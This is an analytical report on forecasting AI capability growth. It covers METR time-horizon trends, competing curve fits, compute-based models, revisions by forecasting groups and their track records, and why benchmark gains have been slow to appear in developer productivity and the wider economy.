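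*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's time-horizon estimates for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point was in June 2025. The sigmoid typically missed the measured horizons by about five minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

That comparison favours the sigmoid partly because Ge and colleagues measured the errors in minutes. A ten-minute error therefore counts the same for GPT-4, with a horizon of about four minutes, as for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a horizon of 161 minutes, so the few longest horizons determine the fit. METR fits the logarithms of the horizons, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. The comparison also favours the sigmoid because it has three adjustable values, while the exponential has two.

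A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. Leading horizons were about two hours or less in mid-2025, so this curve would have levelled off at about four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 soon passed that level, and even the lower end of its interval was above it. Ge and colleagues had offered the curve to show how fragile the case for continued exponential growth was, not as a forecast, and they regarded such growth as plausible.

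Ge and colleagues' second argument is better. They treat a model's horizon as the product of two technologies, each with its own S-curve. These are the basic language model and reasoning, which is training that teaches a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. OpenAI introduced reasoning with o1-preview in September 2024. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points keeps growing roughly exponentially, though at a falling rate, until the last curve flattens. On their fit, basic models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. If that is right, anyone who extends METR's line is assuming that something new will take over from reasoning.

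Scott Alexander answers the objection in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026). He agrees that every exponential ends, and describes the airspeed record much as Ge and colleagues describe AI. Propellers, turbojets and later engines each improved until they reached a limit and something better replaced them. This ended with ramjets, at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody had enough reason to go further. But he argues that knowing a curve must flatten is not enough to predict when it will. United Nations forecasters repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters repeatedly predicted the same for the growth of solar power, but both trends continued.

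The best way to date the end of a trend, on this view, is to understand what drives it, as epidemiologists do when they estimate how many people a disease can still infect. For someone who has no such understanding, Alexander recommends Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted already. A common version of the rule gives the probability that a trend of age A ends within a further time s:

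s / (A + s)

If AI's rapid progress began in 2019, it is about seven years old, and the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

This rule's weakness is that the age depends on which trend one means. Growth at three to four months per doubling began only in 2024. If we take its age as three years, the chance that it ends within two more is 2/5, or 40%. Lindy's Law is therefore a reasonable answer to people who expect all progress to stop next year, but a much weaker argument that today's pace will last long enough to reach distant targets.

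### If computing power grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model what drives the trend. Their starting point is that the computing power AI companies use for research and training, usually called compute, has grown exponentially alongside the horizon. If companies can't keep increasing their compute at the same rate, the horizon should grow more slowly too.

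The model has two parts. The first makes the horizon Y depend on training compute C multiplied by A, the efficiency of the training methods:

Y = F(A × C)

The second says that A improves as companies spend more compute on experiments, while new ideas may become harder to find. After a short adjustment, A grows at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. If compute for experiments and for training grow together, the two parts combine into one rule:

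growth rate of horizon = c × growth rate of compute

Both rates were roughly constant from 2019 to 2025, which implies that c is constant too. If compute growth halves, horizon growth also halves and the doubling time doubles.

The rule implies that for models trained by the same methods, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in compute. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each model had used its compute. The line flattened slightly at the top. Because they had tested only two families, they called the result consistent with the theory but not decisive.

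The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it arrives seven years later than under simple extrapolation. This delay is longer because the 80% horizon starts out shorter, so more of its growth to one month happens after the slowdown. If the slight flattening in the test is real, the delays grow, and the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% success rises from two years to seven.

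These delays depend heavily on how long the horizon is when compute slows, and it has grown a lot since 2025. Starting from 27 hours, models reach a working month at 50% success by mid-2028 even at the slow rate, so little of the four-year delay would remain. At 80% success the horizon is about five times shorter, and a month is five doublings away. That takes 18 months at the fast rate and almost three years at the slow one, so a slowdown in 2028 could still postpone it. Targets longer than a month are still subject to the full delays.

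The recent acceleration is also hard to reconcile with the rule that horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. According to *METR Time Horizons*, horizons began to grow twice as fast in 2024, although companies' computing costs were not rising any faster than before. Improvements in method can evidently raise the rate for a few years, though the post predicts that this boost will run out.

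Whitfill and colleagues also assume that compute, not labour, limits progress in methods. Including human researchers made little difference to their result, since halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. They say their model stops applying if AI systems do enough of the research to speed up progress without more chips.

Forecasts based on models of causes can be as fragile as those that extend a trend line. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model, which estimated when computing power would match what the human brain uses. It put the arrival of AI with general human-level ability around 2050, but later analyses with updated inputs moved the central estimate to around 2030. Modest changes to the model's assumptions about the brain can also shift the date by decades.

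### Which level counts

METR's self-contained tasks offer little guidance on what a one-month horizon would mean, because most work that takes people months involves other people. One month still sounds like a natural target because people think of a month's work as a real project. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project while a manager gives the usual feedback, or could do the whole job alone. METR's measurements don't show which of these a three-year horizon would mean. Different reasonable choices of long tasks could also produce quite different trends.

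The date also depends on how reliability is measured. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* distinguishes a task of average difficulty for its length from a task picked at random. Some tasks are far harder than others of the same length, and these lower the success rate on randomly picked tasks. Requiring 80% success on random tasks rather than average ones moved the exponential curve's date for a one-month horizon from February 2029 to October 2030. METR staff agreed that random tasks are the right standard but doubted that the effect is so large. An employer choosing which work to hand over would still need the date for random tasks, because nobody knows beforehand which tasks will be hard.

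Definitions can affect the date far more than any of this. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Forecasts also differ in whether they date a capability, its use or its consequences. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. An extrapolated time horizon gives a date only for the capability, and only for the kind of work in the tests.

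The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, estimates when an Automated Coder will arrive. It defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group measures progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, like A × C in Whitfill and colleagues' model. A forecaster chooses the horizon an Automated Coder would need and how much effective compute each further doubling of the horizon will take. Those two choices determine the total effective compute required, and the model projects when the leading company will reach it.

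The required horizon is a matter of judgement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo cut his from three years to one, at 80% success, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

The curve's shape has a much larger effect. One setting, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", controls whether each doubling of the horizon takes more or less effective compute than the one before. Kwa reported that changing it could move the forecast date of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. The setting works like the ratio r in the earlier example, where a change of 10% per doubling in either direction moved the date of a distant target by years. METR's data do little to narrow down its value.

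In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear which time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and they call these huge weaknesses of the method. In August 2026 they added two other ways to estimate the effective compute required, one from AI companies' revenue and one from coding uplift, meaning how much faster software engineers at those companies work with AI. They prefer uplift, and extrapolate the doubling time of uplift minus one, so that no speed-up counts as zero. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, they work twice as fast after one doubling and three times as fast after two. This avoids guessing what a year-long task is, but a forecaster still has to decide how long each doubling will take, and how large the speed-up must be before a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI.

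## How forecasters revise, and how past forecasts turned out

### One forecaster's estimate for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who built the Biological Anchors model and now works at METR, published predictions for 2026 in Planned Obsolescence on 14 January. The longest time horizon METR had measured was then about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. She wrote that the trend since 2019 would lead to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

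Going from five hours to 24 in the 13 months after Opus 4.5's release requires a doubling every 5.8 months, and reaching 40 requires one every 4.4 months. Later in January, METR estimated that the doubling time since 2024 was 3.6 months, which would have led to more than 60 hours. Cotra had therefore given less than a one-in-five chance that the recent pace would continue.

In February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours. By March Cotra considered her January median much too low. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. METR's set had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications, work that would take a person weeks or months.

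Her revised forecast has both a higher starting point and a faster growth rate. At the rate implied by her January median, 12 hours in February would grow to about 43 hours in December. Reaching 100 hours by then also requires the faster rate, a doubling every three and a half months. The higher starting point accounts for about two-fifths of the change, measured in doublings.

One model's result isn't enough to show a faster rate, but Cotra had another reason to expect one. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, whereas a project of many months consists mostly of shorter jobs. If AI agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might manage the project while others do the pieces, and the horizon could then grow very quickly. She doubted that this would fully work, because people on a long project also need a shared understanding of the whole.

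Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours in November, which is close to Cotra's January median and far below her March guess of 100 hours. But they used harder tasks, and her March guess was about tasks like the old ones. For 100 hours to have been right, the change of tasks must have lowered the result by 1.9 doublings. When METR revised its task set in January, the largest change for any model was about 1.2 doublings, though the November tasks may differ more from the old ones than the January tasks did from the set they replaced.

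If harder tasks shorten the measured horizon, the same models would score above 27 hours on the old set, so January's median of 24 hours was probably too low. Nobody can say by how much, because the old set has no task longer than 30 hours. The figure also leaves out the unreleased models that AI companies use internally.

Cotra's colleagues had made similar guesses. A METR staff member informally polled about a dozen of them when the record horizon was still 2 hours 42 minutes. On average, they gave a 68% chance that it would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32, provided METR still reported a comparable figure. They gave only about a 60% chance that METR would do so. If the November figure counts as comparable, they favored the correct outcome on both questions, though this is only one success because both questions concern the same number.

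Cotra changed her forecast of consequences far less than her forecast of the horizon. In January she gave a 10% chance that AI would be doing all AI research, without needing humans, by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high. After Opus 4.6 she thought 10% was about right again, because full automation would also require research judgement and creativity, and AI still trailed human researchers in both.

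### Eighteen months of forecasts

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress, as Cotra did in January. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

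Several of the predictions come from LEAP, a Forecasting Research Institute panel that collects forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and gave higher forecasts than most of its members on the two benchmarks listed here.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
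| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
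| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The largest miss was in mathematics. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea.

Todd traces his early errors partly to choosing between the slow trend and the faster one that began in 2024. He often forecast halfway between them, and progress stayed on the faster one. He also misjudged how low scores grow, which is easy to do because the function behind the capabilities index is S-shaped. A rise from 2% to 4% takes an increase of 0.71 in the function's input, and a rise from 10% to 20% takes 0.81, but a rise from 10% to 12% takes only 0.20. Someone who sees a low score rise by two points and expects two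 more will forecast far too low.

Superforecasters may have done badly because their skill was established on a different kind of question. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) describes a 2015 study, led by the psychologist Barbara Mellers, in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. But the forecasts for the end of 2026 were made about 16 months ahead, about quantities that can double several times in that period. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had caught up with superforecasters on its regularly updated set of questions.

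Some groups did much better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey about that year and found that most of the median forecasts were close. The median for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, forecasters expected 60% and models reached 72.6%. The main failure was Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, where the median was 20 points too low. In August 2025, Todd expected a lower FrontierMath score for the end of 2026 than these respondents had expected for the end of 2025. Whether forecasters underestimated AI therefore depends on which forecasters are considered and how far ahead they were looking.

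Most forecasters were right that AI would not have large effects on output or employment by now. Superforecasters were too cautious about AI's test scores, but their caution has so far not made their economic forecasts less accurate. Revenue and workplace use both grew somewhat faster than people expected, though these forecasts missed by less than those for test scores.

### The record of *AI 2027*

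The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents in the scenario improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, and in 2027 become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

The scenario followed the course of events its authors thought most likely. When slow outcomes can stretch over decades, the most likely date for an event comes well before the median, the date by which it has a 50% chance of happening. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, put his median for a superhuman coder at 2030, while the group's model gave December 2028.

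The group first moved its dates back. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its earlier model had. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before that point.

The forecast dates then moved earlier again. By April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues had moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An August update moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier. On 30 September Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that he would guess a 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

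Six weeks later the group revised its forecasts sharply, mainly because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments slowed development substantially. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

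The group worked out from METR's estimate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Its existing model simulates many possible futures, and the group kept only those with that speed-up in November 2026. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those futures was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May made the dates later, because it ruled out some of the fastest growth. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

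The February date deserves the least trust. Even with the most aggressive settings, the model had given a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance, so the filter keeps only the model's most extreme futures. Those futures show how such a speed-up can happen in the model, but Anthropic's may have happened differently. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in the model but reached no firm conclusion. The simpler extrapolations avoid this problem, but most of them leave out the further acceleration that the full model was built to capture.

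People have also graded *AI 2027* itself, with very different results. In an early assessment, the group found that events were moving at 65% of the predicted pace. Second Thoughts objected that benchmark scores and data centre construction accounted for most of that figure, while the speed-up of AI research was only 17% of the predicted amount. Revenue was at 80%. One of the graders replied that revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and by Todd's figures Anthropic was then earning about $65 billion.

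In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised the overall grade to between 70% and 90%. The scenario put China's leading AI company about six months behind the best American models, and they found it was roughly four months behind. But China had not merged its AI projects into one, which the scenario predicted would happen in mid-2026, and public attention to AI had not risen in the survey they used to track it. Kokotajlo calculated that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress ran at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 if it ran at 60%.

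Naam grades the *AI 2027* scenario on the length of real research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI. The length of tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the scenario had predicted. So the scenario was much too aggressive on everyday research work, though it was too cautious on revenue.

### Why track records are hard to score

The grade for research speed-up shows how uncertain some of the outcomes are. In the early assessment, the speed-up was the measure furthest behind the scenario. By November, if METR was right, it was five months ahead of the scenario. Some of that change is real, but researchers infer the speed-up from staff surveys and the pace of new models rather than observing it directly. By August, the group had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario.

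The choice of questions also affects how accurate a forecast appears. Lifland and colleagues say that their grade depends on which measures they include and how they combine them. In August they dropped predictions whose dates had passed, including those for benchmark scores in mid-2025. Dropping them makes sense for judging the current pace, but less so for judging the whole record. Todd wrote his review weeks after AI had solved hundreds of open mathematics problems, which made mathematics an obvious subject to include. A list of questions fixed in 2025 would be better evidence than one drawn up afterwards, though neither review is dishonest.

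The questions are also correlated, because benchmark scores tend to rise together and better models bring in more revenue. If progress is faster than expected for 18 months, a forecaster's estimates will be too low on nearly every line of Todd's table. Six misses in the same direction are therefore much closer to one mistake than to six. A single slow year could make the cautious forecasters look accurate again.

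Tests can also change between a forecast and its outcome, as METR's have since mid-2025, and so can the meaning of the forecasts. Since August, the AI Futures Project has given dates on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, some of its members allowed for government intervention and others didn't. If a government pauses AI development in 2027, that won't prove the latest forecasts wrong, but it will make them impossible to check.

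### Large revisions after a single report

Lifland moved his median forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027 within days of METR's report. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, agreed with the direction of such changes but said that many of them looked like corrections for an earlier failure to update. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months. He asked what people had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to show.

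According to probability theory, a forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after the next piece of evidence, weighted by the chance of each result. Suppose someone was 80% sure that METR would confirm a large speed-up and, if it did, would put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at 60%. Before METR published anything, that person should already have put the chance at 48% or higher (0.8 × 0.6).

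The AI Futures Project did not break this rule. Its model gave a speed-up of this size less than a 4% chance, so the group was right to revise its forecast by a large amount when it saw one. Critics would have to argue that the probability was too low.

There is some evidence for that. In Anthropic's staff surveys, which the group discussed in August, the reported speed-up in coding had risen from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, about six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 that its overall progress was at least 1.5 times as fast as before. Kokotajlo's figure for the Senate, at about the same time, was close to his August figure.

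METR's researchers supplied evidence that outsiders could not have obtained. Results from public models alone were also consistent with Claude Mythos Preview being a one-off jump, with no change in the underlying pace. Mowshowitz doubted that reading but accepts that it was valid until METR added results from Anthropic's internal models. The staff surveys were also weak evidence, because an earlier METR study had found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI speeds them up. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) said he learned from the assessment that AI was already speeding up research much more than he had realised and was also improving faster, either of which would bring full automation closer.

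This answer justifies waiting for an independent check before believing a company's account of itself, but not a probability as low as 4%. A forecaster who distrusts the only available evidence should be very unsure how large the speed-up is, and someone that unsure would have given more than a 4% chance to a figure only slightly above Anthropic's own.

Others think the revisions went too far. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, calls them suspiciously asymmetric and argues that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research. People who expect slow progress often accept that AI will automate that research but doubt that the resulting systems could master other fields without slowly gathering data from them. METR's report has no evidence on this step, so the AI Futures Project's 35% to 65% for all white-collar work depends on an assumption already in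 its model. Tadepalli is right about this, and it makes that forecast much weaker than the one for AI research. The charge of asymmetry fits the group less well, since it had lengthened its timelines a year earlier.

Outsiders also had to take much of the report on trust, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who by then thought some of the evidence, taken naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence.

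Smaller revisions, made as each result arrives, are easier to defend. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives an example. Two models had done much better than its author expected, but this alone justified only a small revision, because some models will always be large jumps in capability. When their successors also beat expectations, the author revised further.

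Forecasters can also say in advance what would change their minds. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, published in spring 2026, Todd judged it too early to say that progress had sped up again and listed signs to watch over the next three months. One was whether Mythos would reach a horizon of about six hours at 80% success, which would have been six months of progress in two. In October he still described six hours as on track for the end of the year, so Mythos had evidently fallen short. Another sign was a better estimate of how much AI was speeding up research, which METR's report provided in November.

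## Why rising test results may not yet show in work or the economy

Forecasters who underestimated AI's test scores were still roughly right about jobs and output. One explanation is the effect lag, the delay between AI improving on tests and that improvement showing in work or the economy. Part of the lag arises because a model that passes METR's tasks may still not save anyone time on ordinary tasks. The rest arises because organisations have to change how they work before any savings on those tasks show in national statistics.

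### Context, reliability and the cost of checking

In spring 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. Most emails take far less time than that to write, yet people still wrote their own. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) attributes this mainly to missing context. A reply about a joint project depends on earlier conversations and on what the sender wants, and a model usually isn't given either. To supply that context, a company might have to record its meetings and decide who may see the recordings.

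Test results also depend on the subject tested. Ho cites Tamay Besiroglu's calculation that a time-horizon chart based on chess would have given early-1990s computers horizons of hours or days. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, a 2026 comparison of agent benchmarks with human occupations, found that the benchmarks mostly cover work outside the areas where most labour and economic value lie.

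How reliable a model has to be depends on how much its work costs to check. Suppose a task takes a person t minutes, an agent succeeds with probability p, and instructing the agent and checking its work take r minutes. If the person redoes every failed task from scratch, the expected time with AI is

r + (1 − p) × t

If a person has to do the task themselves whenever the AI fails, using AI saves time on average only when instructing it and checking its work take less time than the task normally takes multiplied by the AI's chance of success. For a one-hour task with a 50% chance of success, that limit is 30 minutes. A programmer can often check a small fix in five minutes by running it. A lawyer may need as long to check a contract as to draft it, so even a perfect agent saves no time until the lawyer trusts it enough to check less.

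If nobody checks an agent's work, the agent has to be far more reliable, because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time gets all ten right only about 60% of the time.

### METR's trials with experienced programmers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested whether AI saved time on real work. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI, which mostly meant a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

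The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

An earlier trial at Google, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), had the opposite result. It gave 96 engineers a complex programming task and estimated that AI cut the time they needed by about 21%, though with a wide confidence interval. The developers in METR's trial worked in code they already knew very well, which probably left AI less to contribute.

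METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Results published in February (METR, 2026) suggest that AI had begun to help. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference.

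METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken.

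This kind of selection can hide a large part of the benefit. If AI saves developers 18% of their time on the three-quarters of their work that they submit and 60% on the quarter they withhold, it saves about 29% overall. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) started from an overall speed-up of 6% and tried to correct for the missing tasks and people. Under assumptions chosen to favour AI, the speed-up rose to 20%. A benefit of around 20% is therefore plausible for early 2026, but the trial gives little support for a much larger one.

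Developers' own estimates are far higher. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The gap could be because people use AI partly for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR's staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

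### Code that passes its tests but isn't finished

In the first trial, developers worked more slowly with AI on tasks of about the length that METR's chart suggested AI could complete with a 50% success rate. To find out why, METR (2025) had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two of the same projects. These tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, close to what the chart would predict.

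METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand, and none was ready to add to the project. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests for the new code, and three had poor documentation. The staff estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix an attempt, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests.

By those estimates, AI should have saved time, since 42 minutes is about half of 1.3 hours. But the estimates leave out the time needed to instruct the agent. The reviewers could also find mistakes by comparing the agent's code with a finished human solution, which a developer doing the task for the first time doesn't have.

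The sample was small, and both projects have unusually strict standards. A simple prototype may not need documentation. Newer models write better code, but METR reported in a March 2026 note that many solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, would still not be accepted into the projects they were written for.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's internal figures cover real work that its researchers gave to agents. For the first set, which OpenAI published in September 2026, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI also sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. Over half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

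The November figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own. OpenAI estimated that success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

Agents can be very useful even at these rates. In an informal poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). A researcher who can check results quickly and run several attempts at once loses little when one fails.

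In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam reads the company data much less favourably. He contrasts 80% horizons of 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with benchmark-based estimates of several hours. The gap for OpenAI would be wider if he had not raised its figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks set by researchers and for faults in the agents' tools.

The benchmark figure in his comparison is partly an extrapolation. He compares OpenAI's 16 minutes with an estimate of almost nine hours, but the longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he shows is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. He gets the larger number by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into horizons. If that conversion fails for the newest models, the gap is smaller than he calculates.

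### Whether the gap is growing

Naam's most important claim is that the length of tasks AI can complete in real work is falling further behind the length it can complete in tests. A constant gap would delay the effects by a fixed number of doublings, but a growing gap means the chart also overstates how fast AI is improving at real work. METR's practice of timing people who are new to a project can't explain a growing gap, because it affects the results for old and new models alike.

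OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. If every task falls at the middle of its band (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), METR's success curve gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6 times |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

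Over the same seven months, a benchmark horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would have grown 3.9-fold. At 50% success, the internal horizon doubled every five months, which is slower than METR's recent trend but faster than its trend since 2019 of doubling every seven months. The gap between the benchmark and internal horizons therefore became about one and a half times as wide. At 80% success it became three times as wide, which fits Naam's claim.

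The 80% result is much weaker evidence, because it comes from extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of minutes. If agents had succeeded on 30% of the longest tasks in October instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes instead of 16, even though the agents would have done worse. Success rates on tasks of under an hour, which OpenAI also tracks, are a better guide to that horizon. Google has published figures for only one period, so its figures can't show growth.

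Changes in which tasks researchers delegate could distort either result. Infobae reported that OpenAI warned some of the improvement may come from the choice of tasks. If researchers moved a tenth of their requests from writing serving code (25% success) to monitoring training runs (79%), overall success would rise by more than five percentage points with no change in the model. Task choice could equally hide improvement. In September OpenAI reported that its researchers were delegating harder work as the agents improved, which would hold down success rates even among tasks of similar length.

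The estimates of human time are also uncertain, because nobody timed people on these tasks. Naam is right that the available figures show slower growth at work than on tests, but those figures cover seven months at one company, and the mix of tasks changed during that time.

Some evidence from finished work points to faster change. Epoch AI studied contributions to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced changes that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models made those time estimates, and a large amount of code isn't necessarily valuable. But success rates for agents working alone don't measure this kind of gain, because the contributors combined agents' work with their own.

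### From faster tasks to a changed economy

When AI speeds up only some of the tasks in a job, the whole job speeds up by less. If AI triples the speed of tasks that take a third of someone's time, the whole job takes 78% as long as before. Even if AI did those tasks instantly, the job would take 67% as long.

The effect on a country's economy is even smaller. According to Todd, people did 5.7% of work tasks with AI help at the end of 2025. If AI saved a quarter of the time on those tasks, it saved about 1.4% of all working time. Productivity growth already varies by about that much from year to year, and output rises only if people use the saved time productively.

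Electricity is the standard example of a technology whose benefits came late. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David traced its spread through American factories. Thomas Edison's company opened power stations in London and New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power. Their share took about two more decades to reach half.

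At first, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The larger gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put them in cheaper single-storey buildings. This change required new buildings and differently trained workers, and owners were reluctant to scrap factories that still ran well. Manufacturing productivity did not rise sharply until the 1920s.

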